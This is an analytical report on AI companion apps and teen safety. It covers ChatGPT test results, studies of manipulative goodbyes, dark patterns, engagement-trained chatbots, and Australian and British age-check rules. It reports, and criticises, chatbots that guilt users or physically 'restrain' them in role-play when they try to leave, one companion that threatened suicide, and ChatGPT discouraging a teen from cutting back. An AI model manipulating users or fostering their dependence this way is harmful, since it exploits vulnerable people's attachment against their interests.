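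The results on companionship were mixed. ChatGPT refused every request for explicitly romantic or sexual role-play, but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the tester's partner. It turned down a tester who confessed to a crush, then offered to keep chatting "in a friendly way". When a tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It usually suggested talking to a trusted adult when a teenager described trouble with another person, but rarely when the worry was about ChatGPT itself. These replies fall short of OpenAI's stated standard, though some teenagers might find a colder response to confessing a crush humiliating.

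#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputes the findings, most strongly on parental alerts. Testers had talked about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts without triggering an alert. OpenAI said that much of this testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). When the institute checked, some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. OpenAI's explanation could account for some of the missing alerts, but apparently not all. The institute could settle much of the dispute by publishing the linking time for each account.

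The institute also tested whether OpenAI's software would recognise a child using an adult's account. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning middle school and saying that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched on the teen protections. OpenAI says that it relies on several signals, can take up to two weeks to decide, and adds some weaker protections in the meantime. The test was too short to show that the software fails, but two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old in a crisis, and waiting seems hard to justify once a child has stated their age.

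OpenAI says that in its own, larger dataset, ChatGPT displayed crisis hotlines to under-18s more often during the period. OpenAI and the institute could both be right, because total referrals can rise while some of the children who most need one don't get one. The institute found that ChatGPT had become much more likely to name a hotline for drug and alcohol problems, and that it offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder that did not need one.

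ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. Common Sense Media's testers wrote the prompts, so the results can't show how often real teenagers have such conversations.

### Should rules for companions cover assistants?

The main argument for applying companion rules to general assistants is that the label makes little difference to users. A teenager who tells a chatbot that she wants to die needs the same response from ChatGPT as from Replika. If the rules apply only to products sold as companions, companies also have a reason to drop the word "companion" and keep the features, and users who dislike the rules can switch to an assistant.

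However, companionship accounts for very little of what people do with assistants. Around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). An identity check on every assistant would affect a large part of the population, mostly people who want help with an email or a recipe. Assistants may also need fewer new rules, since Common Sense Media's tests in 2025 suggested that general chatbots tended to have stricter safeguards than companion apps, according to Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025).

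One compromise is to apply the rules only to companion-like conversations, but a company would first have to find them. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 conversations with an assistant are companion-like, and that the company's software catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 980. That is about 20 ordinary conversations, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. The company would also have to analyse all 1,000 conversations, including those of people who confided in the assistant because they thought nobody was watching.

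How much those errors matter depends on what the user is shown or asked to do as a result. An unneeded reminder that the chatbot is software takes a few seconds to read, but a mistaken demand for a passport could drive away someone like the father with the sick child, just as he has started to talk about how he is coping.

Some duties don't require sorting conversations by purpose. Regulators can require the company behind any assistant to make sure it responds properly to suicidal users and doesn't claim to be human, and to give notice before withdrawing a model that people have grown attached to. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also favour rules against particular conduct, such as deliberately creating dependency, over blanket restrictions that could remove real benefits. Stricter measures, such as age checks, could apply when a company offers a romantic or sexual mode, because the company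 knows what the feature is for without reading anyone's messages. Those measures would not cover a user who slowly turns a plain assistant into a boyfriend. If he is an adult and not in danger, it is hard to see what a regulator should do beyond making sure that the company doesn't encourage his dependence.

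## Design for engagement in companion apps

Outsiders can't see a company's usage records, but anyone can download its app and examine it. Features such as points for daily visits, or pleading messages shown to users who try to leave, may reveal how the developers want people to use the product, whatever they call it. Developers choose the prices, buttons and notifications, but a language model generates most of what the companion says, and the developers may never have seen those words. A pleading exit screen is therefore stronger evidence of a company's purpose than a pleading reply in a chat.

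### What happens when a user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of real conversations across three datasets. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

They then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two researchers classified them by hand. The goodbyes were staged, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

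On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one of six tactics that the researchers class as emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app with no paid extras at the time, used none of them. Including its 200 replies would lower the overall rate to 31%.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye, in a later experiment |
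|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 |
| Restraining the user | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 1.59 |
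| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested |
| Polite farewell, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

Some of these categories are debatable. The most common one includes "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might say. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A possessive character, such as a mafia boss who grabs someone's arm in a story, may be what its creator wrote and its users enjoy. Replika's 31% is harder to explain that way, because Replika sells a single companion that Luka itself designed.

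To test the tactics, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of the first five tactics. After that they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers measured engagement by the messages, words and seconds that followed the goodbye. Participants who got the polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average, and those who got the "one more thing" reply stayed for 98, about six times as long. The paper's best-known figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages.

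Curiosity explained much of the response to "one more thing", while the other tactics tended to provoke short, angry replies. Participants didn't stay because they enjoyed the chat. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written again, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to the chatbot. Part of the effect is unsurprising, since anyone who hears that there is one more thing has to ask what it is. Staying an extra 80 seconds once does little harm, and the experiment didn't test what happens if people do so every night. But the tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship with the chatbot, as it worked equally well after five minutes of chat in a further experiment.

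The tactics can also harm the company. Another 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from an invented app and rated their reactions from 0 to 100. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after "I need you" and 74 after the grabbed arm. The last two replies also made people more willing to warn others and more inclined to think that the company deserved a lawsuit. "One more thing" had no significant effect on any of these ratings, although it had kept people talking longest. A company that tracked only engagement and complaints would therefore have good reason to keep using it.

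### Points, paywalls and exit screens

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, chosen from more than 130 apps for their large user bases and focus on simulated relationships. One researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use, paid use and cancellation, and recorded the screen. The whole team coded the sign-up recordings and then revised its questions. Two people independently coded the rest of each app and met to compare notes. The team counted a dark pattern wherever the design manipulated information or choices for the company's benefit and at the user's expense, "regardless of designer intent".

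One study found 276 instances of dark patterns in companion apps. Of these, 87 involved information, such as a feature listed as free whose limits appeared only in the small print. Another 100 involved choices, and just over half of those made one option more prominent, typically with a large "subscribe" button next to a small "X". The remaining 89 didn't fit existing definitions and included pop-up advertisements and relationship levels. The coders disagreed about 12% of these 89, twice the average rate, and sometimes put patterns in this group because they were unsure how to classify them. The total also gives every instance the same weight, so a small "X" counts as much as a hidden price.

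The team separately recorded 171 instances of anthropomorphism, in which the app presented a character as having feelings, hunger, a past or the ability to go out for coffee. Of these, 67 came from the interface and 84 from the language model, and the coders couldn't determine the source of the other 20. People who download a companion app presumably want a humanlike character, so providing one isn't a trick in itself.

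Replika's listing promises better mental well-being, while the app gives users in-app currency for their first visit each day and tracks the "level" of their relationship. The companion appears behind the subscription offers on screen and responds happily when the user buys it something. Paradot promises "support, companionship, solace", but when users click to see their companion's supposed memories, the app first shows an offer to upgrade. Nomi has no levels, games or shop, but when the researchers told the chatbot they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it replied, "Wait, please don't go!"

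A relationship level that rises with use measures only use, and a company that sells well-being should be able to show that it also tracks how users feel. Levels, currencies and daily rewards are standard in mobile games, so they fit the label "entertainment" rather well. These features don't prove that the apps fail to comfort people, since fitness apps reward daily visits too.

Brigham and colleagues found similar features when they walked through 30 of their 489 apps. Twelve had some form of levels, including seven of the ten most-reviewed apps. Six gave users in-app currency for watching advertisements, and three gave it for time spent in the app. Anna AI Sweetheart, for instance, gave one "gem" for every five minutes. When a user tried to leave a chat, two apps showed a screen in the companion's voice suggesting that leaving would be "cruel". Replika's account-deletion screen showed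 the companion with its arms crossed and the words "Is this the end?" The sample deliberately favoured popular apps, so these counts can't be scaled up to all 489.

### Companions that resist a break-up

In longer relationships, the pleading can go further. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with a chatbot as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one woman tried to leave a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, it said it would kill itself. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app said the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". When a ChatGPT user mentioned that he was tired of studying, the chatbot asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

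Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interfaces that exploit users' impulse to build and look after relationships to get them to act in the product's interest instead of their own. The term is useful because it distinguishes these patterns, which depend on users' affection, from ordinary dark patterns such as a hidden "cancel" button, which work even on people who feel nothing for the app.

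The paper's claim that companies designed their companions to hold on to users is less convincing, because the researchers spoke to users and not to developers. A user created the suicidal companion and based it on a book character with a mental illness. Character.AI hosted the companion and could have blocked its threat, but probably didn't plan it. The 16 volunteers also chose which chats to share, and some had already posted publicly about their relationships, so the study can't show how often companions behave this way. Not all the replies were possessive. When the Replika user said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion encouraged her, though it added, "you always have me".

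### What each way of charging rewards

Companion apps earn money in several ways, and each makes a different kind of use valuable.

A company that charges a flat subscription earns the same from someone who chats for ten minutes a week as from someone who chats all night, but the all-night user costs more to serve because every reply takes computing power. The company gains most from customers who stay subscribed, so it has an incentive to encourage attachment, but not necessarily long sessions.

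Companies that limit free messages earn money from heavy use, because only people who run out have a reason to pay. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Seewa AI, a site that allows ten free messages a day and then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. It had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month, so it had at most about eight subscribers. Even an argument with a companion can lead a user to pay. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said that her AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and that winning him back used up her free messages. The company behind the app may not have planned this, since any long conversation would also use up free messages.

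HereHaven, another small site, gives everyone unlimited messages and charges for longer replies, extra personas and several simultaneous chats with the same character. These extras mainly suit people who write stories. Apps that sell intimacy depend on different paying users. Of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues examined, five charged for explicitly "spicy" or "NSFW" chat, and seven let users dress their companion, mostly for a fee. Someone who wants a friend to talk to about work has little reason to buy either.

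Apps that run advertisements earn more when users visit often. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever a user opens a chat, so ten short chats bring in ten times as many advertisements as one long chat. Re-engagement messages earn nothing directly, but they bring back users who are losing interest. Seewa AI's developer built a system that emails users who have been silent for several days, with lines such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Such an email works only if the user has confided something, so the company benefits when users share personal details.

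A company's prices therefore show which uses it can profit from, but not how much each one brings in. Character.AI and Replika have not published revenue by feature.

### From design to purpose

*AI Companions*, a July 2026 policy brief from the AI Accountability Lab, calls the use of known manipulative designs "a sufficient indicator of the designer's intent". This goes further than the same team's five-app audit, which defined dark patterns regardless of intent, so its count of 276 can't establish that designers meant to manipulate users. Intent can matter legally because the EU's AI Act bans some "purposefully manipulative" techniques.

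It is still reasonable to infer a company's intent from some features. An app that gives users a gem for every five minutes of use is deliberately rewarding time spent. On Seewa AI, users can design a character's appearance for free and meet the paywall only when they click "create". The developer told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible". These features show that a company wants users' time or money, but not whether it wants people to use the app for friendship, sex or stories.

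#### Habits learned in training

A chatbot's words are weaker evidence of intent, because a model can learn to produce replies that discourage users from leaving even if no one designed it to. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from the company behind Chai, is a rare public account of how this might happen. The paper describes a social chatbot's "level of engagement and entertainment" as the critical property to optimise. The researchers trained a second model on users' past conversations to predict which replies would keep people talking. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the system sent the one with the highest score. In tests on live users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of people who kept coming back by more than 30%.

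In the simplest version of the method, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. "Take care" would nearly always fail that test because the user then leaves, while "one more thing" would pass. The system could therefore learn to delay goodbyes even if nobody at Chai had thought about them. The chatbot might also have learned to do this from fiction. Irvine and colleagues had trained it on novels, where lovers' goodbyes are usually dramatic, because training on ordinary conversations made it dull.

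However, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them. It may have changed its methods by 2025, or the choice of characters may matter more than the training. The company's stated engagement target was a poor guide here to how its app handled goodbyes.

General assistants may also be starting to behave like companion apps. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and scored how strongly each one's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. The average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The researchers suggest this is because companies train models on people's ratings of brief exchanges, where warmth is most appealing.

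Such an origin would make a company less blameworthy only at first. The farewell study has been public since August 2025, so the companies it names have had more than a year to check how their apps respond when users say goodbye, and any company that finds the pattern and leaves it in place does so by choice.

#### What users want on reflection

Users might also want a clingy companion. Some people pay for a character who will miss them, and a regulator that prohibited this behavior would be overruling adults about their own fiction. But it is hard to distinguish a wish that people would stand by from an impulse they regret.

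Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people had a single conversation for comparison. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. A moderately warm version had the strongest effects, because people found the warmest one off-putting.

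The researchers also tracked each person's "liking" (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and "wanting" (how sad they were when a conversation ended). Both rose together for 45.2% of participants, as one would expect if the chatbot gave them something they valued. Another 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a sign of dependency. Both percentages include people who talked to the cold versions. Using a warm version instead of a cold one led to about one additional case of the dependency pattern for every 23 people. Feeling sadder at the end of a month-long study is not a diagnosis. Still, the results mean that continued use is poor evidence of approval for a sizeable minority, though it is fair evidence for a larger group.

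Companies could ask users, outside any conversation, whether they want a companion that objects when they leave, and offer a switch to turn the objections off. If most users kept them on, a company could defend the objections as something users wanted.

### Benefits to lonely users

AI companions can help people, which makes engagement design harder to condemn. The researchers who measured the manipulative goodbyes had earlier found that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In that research, people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day over a week.

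Longer trials have found less benefit. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but did not measurably improve their emotional or social health after four weeks. Their participants were a cross-section of British adults, so the average result does not rule out a benefit to the loneliest. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive.

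People who choose a companion for themselves often describe larger benefits. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) report that the 16 young adults who talked about break-ups also said their relationships with chatbots had improved their well-being, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills. Some became more confident about waiting for a partner who would treat them well. Participants also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit, and said it had left them less interested in dating people. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how they would have fared without a chatbot. Brigham and colleagues cite figures from the Reddit community for people with AI partners, where 25.4% of posts described a net benefit and 3.0% described harm, but people who enjoy such a relationship are more likely to join.

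A lonely person can find real comfort in an evening's conversation with a companion app and still gain nothing from its attempts to stop them leaving. Flourish's polite goodbyes show that an app can offer support without pleading with users to stay. Nobody has yet tested whether Flourish's users are better off than Replika's, or whether a companion that lets people leave easily comforts them just as well.

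### Records that would settle intent

The companies hold much better evidence of their intentions than anything visible in the app. The most direct would be the written instructions that developers give the model. A one-line instruction to keep users talking after they say goodbye would be better evidence of intent to prolong use than 1,200 test conversations, and an instruction to let them leave would be strong evidence against that intent.

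Experiments show what a company knew when it made a choice. Suppose a company tests polite goodbyes on 10,000 users and clingy ones on another 10,000. The clingy version adds a minute to the average conversation but doubles complaints. If the company adopts it anyway, it has chosen longer conversations over fewer complaints. If it never ran such a test and the clinginess appeared with a new model, an accident is a more plausible explanation, at least until the first complaints came in.

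Internal targets would show what the staff were trying to achieve. A team that has to increase daily time in the app will build different features from one that has to reduce users' loneliness, even if both work on a "wellness" app. Revenue by feature would show which uses the company could least afford to lose. These figures would be most informative alongside records of a meeting where someone proposed restricting one of those uses and someone else worked out the cost.

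Chai's 2023 paper describes an engagement target and the results of experiments. The company published it only because it was proud of the results. The paper reports gains in conversation length and retention, but not whether the people who stayed longer were glad they had.

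## Age limits and age checks in Australia and Britain

An age limit is a company's statement about who uses its product. Like the label "entertainment", it can be accurate about most users but wrong about those who most worry regulators. Australia's regulator has asked four companion companies how they check users' ages. Britain's regulator is investigating one company under a law that Parliament did not write with chatbots in mind.

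### What four companies told the Australian regulator

On 16 October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent compulsory information notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. It asked how they had protected children between July and September that year. eSafety published the answers in March 2026 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Companies can face civil penalties for not complying with such notices, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, but the regulator did not test the answers it received.

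None of the four had a robust way of checking users' ages. They relied on app-store ratings, self-declared age at sign-up, or both. The ratings kept out few children, because Apple's store enforced them only where someone had turned on parental controls. eSafety's summary does not list the companies' minimum ages, but Character.AI allowed teenagers, since it ran a separate version for under-18s.

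| Company | Response to users it found were under its minimum age | Safety staff | Referred users to help over self-harm | Later change in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Banned or suspended them | 37 | Yes | Age checks; no chat for under-18s |
| Chai | None | 6.5 | eSafety says no; Chai says yes | No free chat |
| Nomi | Banned or suspended them | None dedicated | No | Promised further age checks |
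| Chub AI | Banned or suspended them | None dedicated | No | Blocked Australian users |

Character.AI's 37 safety workers included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. With about 20 million monthly users, the company had roughly one safety worker for every 540,000. Nomi had no dedicated safety staff, but it had only seven employees in total and said that they shared the safety work.

eSafety's report contains conflicting accounts of Chai. The key findings list Chai among the companies that did not direct users to support when they mentioned self-harm, but the report later records Chai's claim that it passed such messages to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". A few test conversations would probably have shown which account was right.

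Chai also said that it rejected sentiment analysis, software that detects whether a text is positive or negative, as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". It tried to classify what the user wanted from the conversation instead. The objection is reasonable, because sentiment analysis could repeatedly flag a tragic love story. But Chai's description of its product as fiction therefore influenced which safety tools it built, and users who are not writing fiction depend on the software to detect that.

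User complaints are a poor measure of what children saw. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography and Chai confirmed 504, while Nomi received none. People who want sexual chat have no reason to report it. The figures also include only material that broke each company's own terms of service, and Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography, so it had no such breaches to count.

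#### Did the notices change anything?

eSafety welcomed the later changes as positive developments, but their dates suggest that other pressures mattered too. By eSafety's own account, Chub AI began blocking Australians on 1 October 2025, two weeks before the notices went out. Character.AI announced its worldwide restrictions on under-18s soon after receiving its notice, but several families were already suing it. Chai reported that it offered no free chat in Australia "as of March 8th, 2026", one day before most of the country's new age-restriction codes took effect. A legal deadline seems a likelier reason for that change than a questionnaire from the previous October.

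Chub AI had already shown that a national restriction can achieve little when a company doesn't support it. When Australian users searched for some companions, the site told them that the law restricted the content and added, "Please use a VPN", meaning a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

### Which chatbots children use for company

eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in 2026. It found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion at some point, but only 8% had used a companion, which would be about 200,000 children nationally. Character.AI was the most popular companion, at 5%, followed by Chai at 1%, with Chub AI and Nomi both below half a percent. In the previous four weeks, 4% of children had used a companion.

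About 2% of all the children, or some 50,000 nationally, had used a companion app intended for adults, which is about a quarter of those who had used any companion. This is the best evidence here that stated age limits fail, although "ever used" could mean a single visit.

Limits on companion apps would not cover most of children's personal conversations with chatbots. Of the children who had used a companion app or an assistant, 54% had done so for what eSafety calls "companion-type purposes", a broad category that includes asking for advice about physical health. A narrower group, 22%, had chatted about their feelings or challenges in their lives. That would be about 430,000 children, more than twice as many as had ever opened a companion app, so many of them must have been talking to an assistant.

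Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked more directly about company in its research for *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Among children who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. The site reports that 81% of online children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot, while Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same figure for ages 11 to 17.

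The British 9% and the Australian 22% don't conflict. A girl who asks a chatbot why her friend has stopped speaking to her is discussing her feelings, but she may not think of the chatbot as company.

### The Australian codes

The Age-Restricted Material Codes mostly took effect on 9 March 2026. The codes require a companion chatbot either to be unable to generate sexually explicit and similar material or to use appropriate age assurance to keep children away from it. The chatbot must also provide crisis and mental-health information. Medium-risk services don't need age checks if they add other protections for children. If a company breaches a direction to comply, a court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

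These duties depend mainly on what a chatbot can produce, so a company can't avoid them by calling its product entertainment. They also apply to general assistants, which makes sense given the survey, and eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, says the line between assistants and companions is beginning to blur. A company can avoid age checks by removing the explicit material, but adults would then lose it too.

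The codes also cover app stores, which had until 9 September 2026 to assess their risks and work out their obligations. Apple announced in February that it would tighten age checks for downloading adults-only apps in Australia. A check in the store could spare users proving their age to each small developer, but it would not cover AI companion websites.

Chai's paywall is harder to assess. Like the payment card that Luka proposed as an age check in Italy, a subscription deters casual visitors, but a teenager can use a parent's card. It also shuts out adults who can't afford it. eSafety welcomed the change without ruling that it satisfies the codes.

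### What Britain's Online Safety Act covers

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) said in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people talk only to the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content.

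An app with a single companion that chats in private and never becomes explicit would therefore be unregulated, however attached its users became. If the app could generate pornography, it would have to check ages. If users could share their chats, the Act would cover the shared content but might not cover the private replies. The Act also covers what an assistant finds when it searches the web. Adding web search could thus bring a companion partly under the Act, even though search has little to do with the risk of dependence.

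Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the Act leaves "a lot of gaps". She said Ofcom might be able to act if a chatbot encouraged self-harm or showed pornography to a child, but that a manipulative or addictive design is not illegal.

#### The investigation of Joi.com

Ofcom's first known case against a companion service is about pornography. On 15 January 2026 it began investigating Novi Ltd, which runs Joi.com, a site with AI characters. According to *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026), Ofcom is concerned that Novi may not have used "highly effective" age assurance, the Act's standard for keeping children from pornography. It also suspects that Novi failed to assess in writing whether children could access the service.

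SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that Novi had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in Britain. Ofcom still listed the case as open in June 2026 and does not appear to have announced a decision since. It has to prove only that the company fell short of its duties, not that any particular child used Joi.com.

Ofcom can act firmly once it has completed a case. In September 2026, it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a compulsory information notice (Ofcom, 2026). The site then had age checks in place. This is some evidence that enforcement works on a provider that Ofcom can identify and that wants to stay in Britain.

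### Britain's planned age limit of 18

In June 2026 the British government said it would set a minimum age of 18 for some chatbots, but its documents describe those chatbots differently. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s* (2026) refers to "romantic companion" chatbots "designed to simulate sexual relationships or roleplay". The department's progress statement to Parliament, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), refers to services that "primarily offer sexualised content". It adds that other chatbots must not offer children features that enable sexually explicit content or role-play.

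Under the first wording, regulators would have to determine what the developers intended, so advertisements and internal instructions would be important evidence. Under the second, they would have to determine how much of the service is sexual, and the answer depends on the measure. In the invented app with 1,000 users, sexual role-play attracted 15% of users but 58% of paying customers, so the company and a regulator could disagree about whether the app "primarily" offers sexual content.

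The rule about features is easier to apply because a tester can check whether a child's account can start an explicit scene. If the government enforces this rule well, the definition of a romantic companion will matter less, since it will determine only whether a 16-year-old loses the whole app or just its explicit features.

None of the three wordings clearly covers a boyfriend chatbot that never becomes sexual, although that kind of attachment was central to the lawsuits against Character.AI. The June press release also promised to restrict "intimate functionalities", which could be read more broadly. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* calls defining such features "a genuinely hard drafting problem" and points regulators to a standard that the engineering body IEEE published in June on chatbots that emulate empathy. The article's author led the work on that standard.

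British companion companies don't have to meet these limits yet. The government's July response, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), says the first regulations will cover social media and take effect in spring 2027. Others are to follow within a year of the response, presumably including the chatbot limits.

A separate plan deals with illegal content. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), dated 8 December, opens a consultation on bringing more standalone chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027. The government took the power to make this change in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April. Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk of their chatbots producing material such as child sexual abuse images or encouragement to suicide.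 The change would close a gap in the Online Safety Act, but the duties would not cover conversations that foster dependence without breaking the law.

### The sites that recruited Character.AI's users

When Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, some looked for a replacement, and small developers tried to attract them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four of these developers for its June 2026 article.

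Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026, said of people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were aged "16 to 25, give or take". Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter in London, got his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. These users came "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities. Noé Campo kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages on which to promote Seewa AI.

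Luong had read many of the conversations on OpenCharacter and said that most were "romantic/sexual roleplays". He thought the users were "on the younger side", but the site collected no data on age, so he had no record that would have obliged him to act. Because his statement is a developer's impression and not a count, it can't show how many of the sexual conversations involved minors.

A larger site would probably have removed some of what the Bureau found on such sites. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner", and others involved incest or coercion. OpenCharacter let users connect AI models whose safeguards had been removed. The only age check on many sites was a tickbox.

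These interviews are the best available evidence that restrictions on one companion product push users towards others, but they don't show how many moved. OpenCharacter had about 100,000 users by Luong's count, while Character.AI had over 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors. Even if every OpenCharacter user had been an American teenager from Character.AI, they would equal fewer than 5% of those accounts. Others may have gone to larger uncensored sites or to general assistants, and some may have stopped. The Bureau doesn't say how many of OpenCharacter's users joined before Character.AI's ban.

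### How age checks work

There are four main ways to establish a user's age.

- **Self-declaration.** The user types a birth date or ticks a box. It costs nothing and reveals almost nothing, but it stops only children who tell the truth or don't know which answer lets them in.
- **Inference from behaviour.** Software estimates age from signals such as what users write or how long an account has existed. Most adults never notice it. But it takes time to gather the signals, and the company may have to analyse private conversations. On a role-play app it could also mistake an adult who writes school stories for a pupil.
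- **Facial estimation.** The user takes a selfie and software estimates an age from it. The user needs no document and the company needn't learn a name, but the estimate is least useful for people close to the age limit.
- **Document checks.** The user photographs a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie to show that it is theirs. A genuine document gives an exact birth date. It also gives someone the user's name, and it excludes adults who have no suitable document.

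Companies can combine these methods or use indirect evidence. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says many British adults will not need a new check for social media, because their account is more than 16 years old, has a credit card attached, or uses an already age-verified email address. Most companion apps are too new to have accounts that old. A phone could also supply the user's age. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said in September 2026 that Apple had introduced age assurance in its operating system that year (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026).

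Few reliable error rates have been published for these methods on companion apps. The Italian authority's tests of Replika and the seven-day test of ChatGPT were too small to give a percentage that applies to a whole population. The British government has asked Ofcom to study which methods can reliably show that someone is over 16.

A single accuracy figure would not be enough anyway, because the mistakes facial age estimation makes depend on the threshold the company chooses. Suppose a system is right on average, and about two-thirds of its estimates fall within three years of the person's true age. If the company admits everyone estimated to be 18 or older, about 37% of 17-year-olds will get in. If it raises the threshold to 23, only about 2% will, but the system will also turn away 84% of 20-year-olds and about 1% of 30-year-olds. A strict threshold wrongly rejects mainly young adults.

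#### One million users

The effect of an age check also depends on how many minors use the product. Suppose a companion app has a million users, 10% of whom are minors, and its age check catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Passed as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

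The check misses 10,000 minors, and 45,000 of the people it flags, or one in three, are adults. It still reduces the share of minors from one in ten of the app's users to about one in 87 of those who pass.

If only 1% of the users were minors, the same check would catch 9,000 of them and flag 49,500 adults. Adults would then make up 85% of the people flagged, even though the software was just as accurate. A company that quotes only the 90% figure would leave out how many of the people flagged are adults.

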